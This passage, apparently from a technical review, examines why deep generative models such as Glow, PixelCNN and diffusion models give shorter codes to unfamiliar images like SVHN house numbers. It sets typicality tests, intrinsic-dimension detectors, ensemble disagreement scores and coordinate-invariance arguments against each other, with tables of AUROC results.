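| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

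The two-sided score improves the SVHN results enough to be useful, but it lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where long codes were already a good signal. The white-noise test does better on five of the six pairs.

With code length as the score, the inversion is even stronger for the Gaussian than for the deep models, with AUROCs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 on SVHN, so it doesn't require a neural network. The same Gaussian detects SVHN almost perfectly when the score is computed from its residuals, so the image sets must differ in simple correlations between pixels. Success on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

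To test that directly, Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100, minus the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, as the unusual one. The white-noise test scored 0.58 with the deep autoregressive model and 0.60 with the Gaussian. It scored 0.84 when they first subtracted a VAE's reconstruction from each image and fitted the Gaussian to what was left. On synthetic images with smaller differences in content, the test had no consistent advantage over plain code length.

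### High density with almost no probability

In the Gaussian example, the densest region is in the middle of the distribution. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes another way for a region to have high density but negligible probability, which is for the model's distribution there to be concentrated near a lower-dimensional surface.

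Their illustration is a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. The main cluster is like a sheet, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The other, far away, is like a thread, wide in one direction and thin in two. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 10^(−8) in the thin ones, and one sample in a million comes from the thread. A cluster's peak density is proportional to its share of the samples divided by the product of its standard deviations. This ratio is about 10^8 for the sheet and 10^(−6)/10^(−16) = 10^10 for the thread. The density at the centre of the thread is therefore about 100 times the highest density in the sheet, although the model almost never generates points there.

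The number of wide directions at a point is its local intrinsic dimension, here 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Kamkari and colleagues propose that images of clothing are like the sheet and digits like the thread. This would explain why inversions go only one way. If the unfamiliar images varied in more directions than the familiar ones, giving them all a high density would take a lot of probability, and the model would generate them. The proposal doesn't explain why a model would put a thread exactly where the house numbers are. Kamkari and colleagues attribute that to how flows learn local pixel patterns, so their account is partly about the model's errors.

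Their detector flags an image if its code is long, or if its code is short and its local dimension is low. To estimate the dimension with a flow, they measure how much the map from noise to images stretches space in each direction around the image, and count the directions where the stretch exceeds a cut-off. With a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and collect the directions in which the model would correct it. The corrections point back towards the sheet or thread, so the number of independent correction directions is the number of thin directions. In both cases, they set the cut-off using only training images.

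| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Flow, code length | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, code length | Diffusion, both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

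The gains on the first two pairs are large, and the method works on single images without a second model. But the scoring favors the method. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues use the best detection rate among them. An operator would have to choose one pair of thresholds without seeing the unfamiliar images. Adding the second threshold also can never lower the score, because one option is not to use it, so the unchanged figures in the last two rows are no evidence that the method is harmless there.

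Guth and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the theory. They estimated the local dimension of ordinary ImageNet photographs by measuring how much added noise their model could not remove. Over a wide range of noise levels, the photographs covered almost the whole range of possible dimensions, and those with the highest density had the lowest dimensions, so short codes and low dimension occur together in familiar images too. They also found that the probability around such images was of the same order as around others. The detector may therefore flag a plain but familiar photograph because of its low dimension.

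### The coin objection

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the inversions on errors in the models and argue that the typical set is an arbitrary way to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. They use the example of a long series of tosses of a coin that gives a one 75 per cent of the time.

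Suppose the series has 1,000 tosses. A one takes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and a zero takes 2 bits. A sequence with 750 ones has a code length of 811 bits, which equals the entropy. A sequence of all ones takes only 415 bits, which is 18 standard deviations below the mean, so it is outside any reasonable typical set. But it is 2^396 times as probable as any particular sequence with 750 ones.

Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly higher probability. If the reason for trusting the typical set is that it is small and holds nearly all the probability, the new set is better. Yet a test based on the new set would accept the all-ones sequence and flag the ordinary sequence it replaced. Taken to its conclusion, this argument favours the original one-sided test, because the smallest set with a given probability consists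 of the sequences with the shortest codes. Nalisnick and colleagues concede in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest.

The best reply is that a detector should take into account where unusual sequences might come from. A stuck or two-headed coin would produce all ones, but it is hard to think of a source that would produce only one particular jumble of 750 ones and 250 zeros. A second code, built for a coin of unknown bias with every bias equally likely, makes this argument exact. It gives the all-ones sequence a probability of 1/1,001, or about 10 bits, which is 405 fewer than the original code. It gives any sequence with 750 ones about 816 bits, 5 more than the original code. If the alternative source is a coin from this family, the detector is right to flag the all-ones sequence and pass a sequence with 750 ones.

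The reply works, but it is inconsistent with the claim that a typicality test needs only the model. The all-ones sequence is suspicious because another plausible source explains it far better. Being outside the typical set is only a sign of this, and some suspicious sequences lack that sign. The sequence that Zhang and colleagues chose to remove from the typical set has all its ones before its zeros. Its code length is the typical 811 bits, so it passes the typicality test, but a code that allowed the coin's bias to change once would describe it in fewer than 30 bits.

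A proof that the test rarely misses unfamiliar inputs would be another answer to the charge of arbitrariness. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, prove a bound on its misses. For an unfamiliar source r, a familiar source q and batches of n inputs, with entropies in natural units, the main term is

e^(−n [KL(r‖q) + H(r) − H(q) − 3ε])

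The first two terms in the bracket add up to the average code length of samples from r under q's code. The bound therefore shrinks with n only if unfamiliar inputs have longer codes than familiar ones. In an inversion, the exponent is positive and the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative in the case the typicality test was meant to handle.

Laine and Tomlin also show that a learned model can have the wrong typical set. They drew data from 20 well-separated Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and trained five models of exactly the right form. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 components, so some components covered several clusters and the empty space between them. The models' typical sets contained almost all the real data, but only about 40 per cent of the models' own samples fell in the true typical set. They suggest training several models and flagging any input that is atypical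 for at least one of them.

### How much the code lengths of images vary

Code lengths concentrate for the Gaussian and the coin because each code length is a sum of many independent terms. Pixels are not independent, so this argument does not carry over to images. Wang and colleagues note that the concentration results they know of cover only certain well-behaved densities and stationary processes, and that photographs fit neither description.

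Guth and colleagues measured the log densities of 50,000 greyscale ImageNet test images of 64 by 64 pixels. These spanned 11.4 bits per dimension, or about 47,000 bits per image, so the highest density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. The log densities followed a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that usually describes the largest of many random values. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of 1.35 bits per dimension, or about 5,500 bits per image, compared with 65 bits for a standard Gaussian in the same 4,096 dimensions.

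The top of this range needs some care because the densest 1 per cent or so of images, going by the fitted curve, have densities that would translate into negative code lengths for stored pixels. The model must be placing spikes there that are narrower than the steps between pixel values. Leaving those images out would shorten the range considerably, but the spread would still be far above 65 bits.

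Images with much lower density than others still turn up because there are correspondingly more of them. In the Gaussian, the growth in volume balances the fall in density at only one distance from the centre, and nearly all the samples lie close to it. In photographs, the two nearly balance over the whole range of densities.

The wide spread of code lengths greatly weakens the typicality argument for single images. By the fitted curve, a band containing the middle 99 per cent of familiar images is about 7.3 bits per dimension wide. Under the 2018 Glow, house numbers took only about 1.1 bits per dimension less than photographs. The two figures come from different image sets, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how easily a single house number can fall within that band. The skew makes detection harder still, because the long tail is on the side of short codes, where the test needs to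 find the inversions. Guth and colleagues saw a similar skew in CIFAR-10 and CelebA, although the Gumbel curve fitted less well.

When code lengths don't concentrate, even the average can mislead. Guth and colleagues use a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Half the samples lie about 32 from the centre and half about 126, and the first group's codes are about 2,000 bits shorter. The average code length is about 1,000 bits from either group's, so no sample has a code length close to the average. A point about 49 from the centre has exactly the average code length. The typicality test would rate it as the most typical point possible, though neither Gaussian has a realistic chance of producing it.

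How often each group occurs has little effect on code length. If the narrow Gaussian supplied one sample in a million instead of half of them, its codes would grow by only 19 bits and would still be nearly 2,000 bits shorter than the others. Guth and colleagues suggest that this explains the inversions, because density in high dimensions depends mostly on how much volume a kind of image occupies and very little on how common it is.

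Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing an input's code length with the distribution of familiar code lengths, and flagging the input if its code length is rare. This would catch the point at 49, which falls in a wide gap between the two groups. But the code lengths of photographs have no such gap, and many familiar photographs have the same code length as a house number.

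## The view that the learned model is wrong away from its data

The typicality argument explains why house numbers never turn up in CIFAR-10 even if a CIFAR-10 model is right to give them short codes. Zhang and colleagues think the short codes are errors in the model. They assume that one could draw images from the CIFAR-10 source forever without getting a house number. A correct model would then give house numbers zero density and an infinitely long code, and a threshold on code length would work. They concede that nobody can test this assumption. Their main argument is that a model can make such errors and still generate good images and compress new photographs well.

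### A leak too small to notice

Suppose a source produces a million different items, all equally likely, and never produces ten thousand others. A perfect model gives each familiar item a probability of 10^(−6). Now suppose the model moves 1 per cent of its probability to the unfamiliar items, divided evenly among them. Each familiar item then has a probability of 0.99 × 10^(−6), and each unfamiliar item has 0.01/10,000, or 10^(−6). The unfamiliar items now have shorter codes, so the AUROC of code length drops from 1 to 0. Yet on average 99 of every 100 samples from the model are still familiar items, and the average code length of familiar items rises by only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits.

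Suppose a model gives most of its probability to N familiar items and leaks the rest to M others, spreading it evenly within each group. The others get shorter codes than the familiar items once the leaked share exceeds M/(N + M). With a million familiar items and 100 others, a leak of 0.01 per cent is enough, and it lengthens the code for each familiar item by about 0.0001 nats.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that image sets may differ in size in this way, because far more combinations of pixels make a textured pattern than a smooth one. In the extreme case, only 2^24 of the 2^24,576 possible images of 32 by 32 pixels are a single flat colour. A model could give each of these a code of 1,800 bits while assigning them a total probability of 2^(−1,776).

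The bound for second codes gives a similar estimate for house numbers. Images on which the SVHN-trained Glow saves as many bits as it does on an average house number have a combined probability of at most 2^(−1,020) under the CIFAR-10 model. Moving this probability back to photographs would shorten their codes by less than 2^(−1,019) bits, so training puts practically no pressure on the model to do it. But no feasible collection of photographs could distinguish a true probability of zero from one of 2^(−1,020), so Zhang and colleagues can't establish from the data that the model's value is an error.

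Maximum-likelihood training also gives an infinite loss to a model that assigns zero probability to a training image, whereas placing a fraction ε of the probability away from the data adds only −ln(1 − ε) to the loss. With limited data, this favours models that spread their probability too widely.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove that the training loss alone places no limit on the density of other images. The construction starts with any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite list of other images. It leaves the density unchanged in a ball around each training image, with the balls small enough to hold at most half the probability together, and moves all the remaining probability into tiny balls around the listed images. Shrinking these tiny balls raises the density there without limit, while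 the training loss stays the same. Such a model would give new photographs zero density, so a test on held-out data would reveal the problem. The leak in the first example is harder to find because it barely changes either the training loss or the held-out loss.

If the loss doesn't determine the codes of unfamiliar images, the model's inductive biases must. These are the tendencies built into its architecture and training procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for these biases in flows.

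### How coupling layers predict pixels

Let x_a be the part of the image that a coupling layer copies and x_b the part that it shifts and scales. The layer turns x_b into

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) × exp(s(x_a))

Large scales increase the likelihood by raising the volume term. But a large scale also pushes y_b away from zero, where the latent density is highest, unless x_b + t(x_a) is small. To benefit from a large scale, the network therefore has to predict x_b accurately with −t(x_a). For a single value with prediction error e, and ignoring later layers, the log density is s − ½e² exp(2s) plus a constant. This is highest at s = −ln |e|, so with the best scale, halving the error shortens the code for that value by one bit. An image gets a short code if the layers can predict its hidden pixels from the visible ones, whatever the image shows.

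In RealNVP, an earlier flow similar to Glow, some layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph or drawing. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a RealNVP trained on clothing and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although it had not been trained on digits. The scales were largest in backgrounds and other patches of uniform colour, which would explain why simple images get the shortest codes.

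Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a horizontal mask, which hides the top and bottom halves of the image in turn. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the second predicted the top half almost perfectly, even for digits. The top of an unfamiliar digit can't be worked out from its bottom half alone, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer then used. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

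Two changes to the architecture obstruct these mechanisms, to test whether they cause the inversions. A cycle mask divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so hidden information must pass through several layers before the network can use it. A bottleneck limits the prediction network's internal signal to a few dozen numbers, too few to copy the image.

| Version of RealNVP | Trained on clothing, tested on digits | Trained on faces, tested on house numbers |
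|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | Digits have shorter codes | House numbers have shorter codes |
| Horizontal mask | Digits still shorter, but the ranking improves | House numbers still shorter, but the ranking improves |
| Cycle mask | Digits longer on average | House numbers slightly shorter |
| Narrow bottleneck | Digits much longer | House numbers slightly shorter |

Narrowing the bottleneck of the clothing model lengthened the codes for digits but barely changed those for clothing, as we would expect if the short codes were errors that a different architecture can avoid. For faces and house numbers, the changes reduced the inversion but didn't remove it, so either some local prediction remains or something else contributes to the inversion.

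Another experiment suggests that a flow learns what its training images show, but that this has little influence on the code. Kirichenko and colleagues used a RealNVP trained on faces to compute the latent values of an image of a house number, then replaced the values for the central 10 by 10 pixels with random ones. When they ran the flow backwards, the centre of the image contained a face and the rest of the house number was almost intact.

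Training on features instead of pixels changes the ranking much more. With 1,792 features per image from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.06 to nearly 1 for CelebA against SVHN. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so lower dimension alone probably doesn't explain the change. However, the classifier had learned from a large labelled collection which differences between objects matter, and a flow trained on pixels lacks that information.

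### Features that all images share

Coupling layers are one way to exploit local regularities. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, argue that such regularities dominate the code length because nearly all natural images share them. As a crude test, they compared each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference was, and summed the log probabilities over the image. This score uses no information about objects, yet its rank correlation with Glow's likelihoods was above 0.83. For small Glows trained on 8 by 8 pixel patches, the correlations were above 0.95.

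Schirrmeister and colleagues also mixed pairs of images using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. They combined the strengths of one image's waves with the phases of the other's. The strengths determine how much coarse and fine detail an image has, and the phases largely determine where its shapes are, so a mixed image looks mostly like the one that supplied the phases. But its likelihood under Glow had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

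If code length depends mainly on shared features, the choice of training set should matter little. Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures, ranked images in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. The part of the code length from Glow's last stage, which works at the coarsest resolution, was much more specific to the training set, with a mean correlation between models of only 0.26. Using that part alone as the score raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929, but for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 only from 0.517 to 0.600.

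The comparison of architectures is the most direct evidence that inductive bias matters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which favours local patterns. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced these networks inside Glow with fully connected ones, which have no such preference, and trained both versions on FashionMNIST:

| Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Bits per dimension | AUROC against MNIST |
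|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 0.81 |

The fully connected version detects out-of-distribution inputs far better, even though it compresses far worse. This contradicts the long-code position's second prediction, that better density models make better detectors.

None of this shows that using local features is a mistake, because even a perfect model of photographs would predict pixels from their neighbours and use most of its bits to encode texture. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the model's mistake is to add too few bits when an image shows a kind of object that was not in its training data.

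### Are flows the problem?

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) object in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* that PixelCNNs show the same inversions, so the architecture of flows can't be the only cause. They propose a more general mechanism, in which simple images gather where the latent density is high.

To test it, they made versions of CIFAR-10 images that ranged from heavily smoothed to very noisy, along with noise images of varying coarseness. They measured complexity by compressed file size and ran the images through five flows trained on CIFAR-10. Two of these, iResNet and ResFlow, have no coupling layers. All five flows mapped simpler images to denser parts of the latent space, which for a Gaussian means closer to the origin. In the three flows whose volume term varies between images, that term also rose as the images became simpler, so both parts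 of the log density were higher for simple images.

Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these measurements. It rests on an inequality relating the complexity C(x) of an image to a small ball of radius ε around its latent point z:

(ε²/L²) × (1 − P(ball)) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x))

Here P(ball) is the latent probability inside the ball, L limits how much the flow stretches distances near z, and C₁ is a constant. For a simple image the right-hand side is small, so Osada and colleagues conclude that P(ball) or L must be large, and that a large P(ball) puts z in a dense region. But in thousands of dimensions a small ball holds almost no probability wherever it is, so 1 − P(ball) is close to 1 everywhere and the inequality gives little information about where z lies.

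The objection about PixelCNNs rules out an explanation based on coupling layers alone. It has less force against the broader idea of local prediction, since a PixelCNN also predicts each value from others, including its neighbours. Lu and colleagues provide further evidence that the high density of simple images doesn't come from simple training examples. They retrained Glow on only the lowest-density tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, which are the busiest ones. The new model ranked the test images in the same order as the original, with a correlation of 1.00.

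The pattern also appears in newer models and other kinds of data. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias towards simple images in rectified flows, which turn noise into images along nearly straight paths. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports it for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Resampling the signals made them smoother and raised their likelihood above that of the familiar recordings, and the most severe resampling gave the highest likelihoods. Segments with completely flat channels also had high likelihoods, which is a practical concern because an operator would want a detector to catch that kind of fault.

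### Separate clusters and a single-peaked prior

The choice of prior, the distribution that a flow or VAE assigns to its latent points, can also put density in the wrong place. The usual prior is a single Gaussian, but many datasets consist of separate clusters, such as trousers and shoes. A smooth invertible map can stretch and bend one connected cloud but can't cut it in two, so some density has to remain in the gap between the clusters.

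Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, demonstrated that a learned model can be wrong away from its data, using a small flow trained on points from two clusters in a plane. Points in the gap between the clusters had a mean log-likelihood of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 for points from the clusters. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the mean for the gap points fell to −40.11.

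Kamoi and Kobayashi next trained models on the trousers and sneakers in FashionMNIST, assigning each class to its own Gaussian. Compared with a single-Gaussian prior, this nearly doubled the average code length of MNIST digits under Glow and raised it by about 70 per cent under a VAE. Training single-Gaussian models on one class at a time had a much smaller effect, so simpler data in each cluster can't explain most of the change. The separation between the Gaussians seems to matter in its own right, and increasing it made the digits' codes longer.

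The method worked less well on photographs. Even the images within one CIFAR-10 class were too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi used only one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. The new prior still had only a limited effect on Glow's codes for SVHN house numbers. So although a gap between clusters can produce spurious density, it probably explains little of the inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

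### Does a better fit help?

If short codes for unfamiliar images are errors, further training might be expected to reduce them, but the results are mixed. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partially trained Glows detect out-of-distribution inputs at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better, although in the 2018 experiments SVHN had shorter codes than CIFAR-10 throughout training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* deliberately degrades a Gaussian mixture model of features from an ImageNet classifier by moving its covariance towards the identity matrix. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

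*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found the opposite in a scientific application. It used a diffusion model to score an input together with another network's prediction for it, and compared the score with the size of the prediction error. The correlation between the two grew stronger during training and was clear after 500 epochs, or passes through the data. This task differs from telling image sets apart because the score includes the prediction as well as the input.

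These results are compatible with the estimation-error view, but they make it harder to test. Held-out code length measures errors on familiar data, and the leak example shows how little it reveals about errors elsewhere. Further training can reduce errors on familiar data while errors elsewhere shrink or grow. Zhang and colleagues also note that flows and PixelCNNs can learn to give long codes to a particular set of unfamiliar images when training includes examples of them, so the networks can make a distinction that ordinary training fails to teach them.

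### Using disagreement between models

Errors that depend on the accidents of a training run should differ between runs. Training ties every model to the familiar data, but nothing comparable ties them together elsewhere. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, use this idea in a score based on five models trained from different random starting points:

score(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

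A low score marks an input as OOD. The score has the same formula as the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which statisticians use to estimate how well a model will predict new data.

This is consistent with the failure of the five averaged Glows in 2018, because averaging likelihoods and penalising disagreement have very different effects. Suppose five models encode a house number in 7,150, 7,250, 7,340, 7,430 and 7,530 bits, and all encode a photograph in about 10,640 bits. Averaging the likelihoods gives the house number a code of about 7,152 bits, which is still far shorter than the photograph's. But the variance of its log-likelihood across the models is about 8,500 in natural units. Subtracting this from the mean log-likelihood gives the house number a score of about −13,600, compared with about −7,400 for the photograph. The detector therefore correctly ranks the house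 number as more unusual, even though all five models give it the shorter code.

The models don't need to disagree by much to cancel the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is about 2,290 nats under the 2018 Glow. If they agree closely on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers, or 0.02 bits per dimension, is enough. The score also depends on the choice of units, because the variance grows with the square of the log-likelihood. If both terms were measured in bits per dimension, the penalty would almost vanish.

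Choi and colleagues reported that, for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.075 to 1.000 on SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 on CelebA. For VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, it rose from 0.423 to 0.766 on MNIST. The score did not improve detection of CIFAR-10 images flipped upside down, where the AUROC stayed at 0.50.

They were puzzled that their score worked. When they fitted several models to samples from a single high-dimensional Gaussian, the score was highest at the origin and fell steadily with distance, as the likelihood does. It should therefore miss images that lie too close to the origin. They tentatively suggest that the likelihoods of house-number images (SVHN) are very sensitive to a model's initialization and settings. In their Glow models, the distance of latent points from the origin did vary more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10.

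Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal only errors that vary from one run to the next. Every member shares any bias that comes from the architecture, and the near-identical rankings that Schirrmeister and colleagues found suggest that much of the error comes from such bias. The disagreement score could still work, because models can rank images in the same order while assigning them code lengths that differ by dozens of bits.

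When Osada and colleagues reran the ensemble score on models trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.748 on SVHN and only 0.340 on CelebA. The original results may therefore have depended on how the original Glow models were trained.

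## The view that a density alone cannot say what is unusual

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that code length would not be a reliable detector even under a perfect model, so removing the learned model's errors may not remove the inversions. They point out that the same picture can be recorded in many ways, such as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or hue, saturation and brightness (HSV), and that a program can convert one record into the other without losing anything. A perfect classifier would give the scene the same label from either record. Le Lan and Dinh think an anomaly detector should be equally consistent. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its decisions should stay the same under any continuous, invertible re-expression of the input, a standard that detectors using only a density do not meet.

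### How two points swap rank

Suppose a factory cuts square tiles whose side lengths x, between 0 and 1 metre, have density 1/2 + x, so large tiles are more common than small ones. A clerk could record each tile's area, z = x², instead of its side length. A small change in a side of length x changes the area by 2x times as much, so the density of the area is (1/2 + x)/(2x).

| Side of tile | Density of the side | Density of the area |
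|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 metres | 1.4 | 0.78 |

A threshold on density treats the small tile as the more unusual one if the clerk records sides, and the large tile if the clerk records areas. The tiles and their frequencies are the same in both cases. By the same formula that gives a flow its density, an invertible map f changes the density to

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

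and the ranking can change whenever f stretches some regions more than others. The determinant for an image combines the stretching in all 3,072 dimensions, so modest local effects add up. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculated how much the conversion from RGB to HSV would change the code lengths of 20 CIFAR-10 images. The change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The difference between those two figures is larger than the gap of about 1.1 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under the 2018 Glow. An ordinary change of colour system could therefore reorder many images, although the calculation doesn't show which way house numbers would move.

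### A map that makes every density uniform

Some maps remove the ranking. In one dimension, one such map replaces each value with the share of the distribution at or below it. For the tiles, this share is F(x) = (x + x²)/2. The slope of F is 1/2 + x, which equals the original density, so the new density, the original divided by the slope, is 1 everywhere. The small tile moves to 0.055 and the large one to 0.855, and both have density 1.

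The version for many dimensions, a Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, takes the values in order, as an autoregressive model does. It replaces each value with the probability of a value no larger than that one, given the values before it. The Jacobian determinant of this map is the product of the conditional densities, which is p(x), so the new density is again 1. Every input then has the same code length, so a threshold can't separate them, and a typicality test accepts them all because each code length equals the average. Yet the map is invertible, so the inputs lose no information.

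Le Lan and Dinh also prove two stronger results. First, by stretching just one of an input's values by different amounts in different places, they can give every point almost any density they choose, including one that reverses the original ranking. Second, requiring a standard distribution doesn't prevent the problem. For any two points in two or more dimensions, a continuous map can swap their densities and leave the overall distribution unchanged. This applies to the Gaussian noise to which a flow maps familiar images, where Bomatter and colleagues look for anomalies.

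Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely use such maps to tamper with inputs deliberately. But they argue that cameras, image processing and downsampling have already applied some map to the scene, usually one chosen without anomaly detection in mind.

### Stored pixels and the choice of grid

A defender of code length can answer that codes use probabilities rather than densities. Converting a stored image to another format without loss doesn't change its probability, so its code length stays the same. A PixelCNN assigns probabilities to stored images directly, so an invertible relabelling can't change which images are more probable. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete inputs. PixelCNNs also show the inversions, so the choice of coordinates can't fully explain them.

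However, the code lengths depend on the chosen grid. If the clerk records sides to the nearest millimetre, the small tile's code is 10.7 bits long and the large tile's is 9.5. If the clerk instead records areas to the nearest thousandth of a square metre, the lengths are 8.4 and 10.3 bits, because one step of area covers about 5 millimetres of side for the small tile but only about half a millimetre for the large one. Image files involve a similar choice. Common formats store roughly the square root of light intensity, which gives dark shades finer steps than bright ones. Equal steps of intensity would shorten the codes of dark images relative to those of bright ones.

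Le Lan and Dinh give an example in which code length misses the obvious anomaly because of the grid. Nearly all the pixels in a picture are close to black, spread evenly over 1,000 shades. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. White is about as probable as any single shade of black, so both take about 10 bits, while the dark grey takes 13.3. A detector based on code length would therefore flag the grey, which looks almost black, rather than the white. If the grid merged all the dark shades into one value, that value would take almost no bits and only white would have a long code.

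The formal argument therefore does not apply to the coding view, but the results of the coding view still depend on a decision about which inputs count as different. Le Lan and Dinh do not object to such decisions when people make them deliberately to add prior knowledge.

Comparing code lengths under two densities is another way to remove the dependence on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same determinant factor, which cancels in their ratio. Dauncey and colleagues point out that the second density can bring the dependence back. For example, Ren and colleagues train their background model on images in which some pixel values are replaced with values drawn uniformly from the possible range, but a uniform distribution in RGB is not uniform in HSV.

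Their remedy uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Since log p_Z and log p_X differ by a term that does not involve the parameters, the gradient is the same in any coordinates, which is also why the choice of coordinates doesn't disturb training. The detector flags images whose gradients have unusual sizes in the network's layers. When tested on single images with a Glow trained on CelebA, it reached an AUROC of 0.988 on SVHN, compared with 0.874 for a typicality test. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.516 on CelebA, so a score that does not depend on coordinates can still miss unfamiliar images.

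### Inputs with zero density

Zhang and colleagues reply that a point outside the support has zero density in every coordinate system, because changing coordinates only divides the density by a nonzero determinant. If they are right that the CIFAR-10 source never produces house numbers, then house numbers have infinitely long codes under that source's density, whatever the coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is positive everywhere, as it is in most trained models. They doubt that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have separate supports, and note that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the supports overlap.

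The overlap is real, but a rough calculation suggests that it would matter little. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from the nearest possible photograph by five levels at every value. The chance that noise turns the photograph into that house number corresponds to a code about 55,000 bits long, more than twice the size of the uncompressed image. The largest shift that Dauncey and colleagues found for HSV is about 5,400 bits, so only a contrived map could rank the house number above ordinary photographs.

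So if the supports are separate, the reply holds for a perfect model, with or without slight noise. It is less reassuring to an operator, whose trained model has no such gap between the two sets, and where changes of a few thousand bits can determine the ranking.

### A blind spot for every test

Zhang and colleagues agree with Le Lan and Dinh that detection needs assumptions about what the unusual inputs are like. They prove in Proposition 1 that for any test that reduces a single input to one number, even a test that uses a perfect model of the familiar source, there is another source on which the test does no better than guessing. Its detection rate for that source equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold.

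The proof relies on many inputs sharing the same score, and the proposition excludes tests whose score uniquely identifies the input. A second source can produce each score exactly as often as the familiar source does, but favour some of the inputs that share a score over others. The two sources then differ, but their inputs have the same distribution of scores.

In their example, the familiar source P produces pairs of independent standard Gaussian values (x₁, x₂). The density depends only on the distance from the origin. Zhang and colleagues construct two other sources that keep this distance:

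- Q draws a pair from P and flips the sign of x₂ whenever the two values have opposite signs, so half the plane stays empty.
- R draws a pair from P and moves it to the point (z, z), where z² = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, so every sample falls on a diagonal line.

Code lengths have the same distribution under all three sources, so the AUROC is 0.5 for both Q and R. A typicality test does no better, since it also uses only the code length. But checking whether the two values are equal would detect R perfectly.

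The same problem arises with Shannon's four-letter source. A source that sends A half the time, B a quarter and C a quarter, but never D, produces 1-, 2- and 3-bit codewords exactly as often as the original. Code lengths therefore can't distinguish the two sources, however many are collected, but counting the letters soon would. Comparing the lengths with those from a second code built for the new source would also work, because the second code is one bit shorter for every C.

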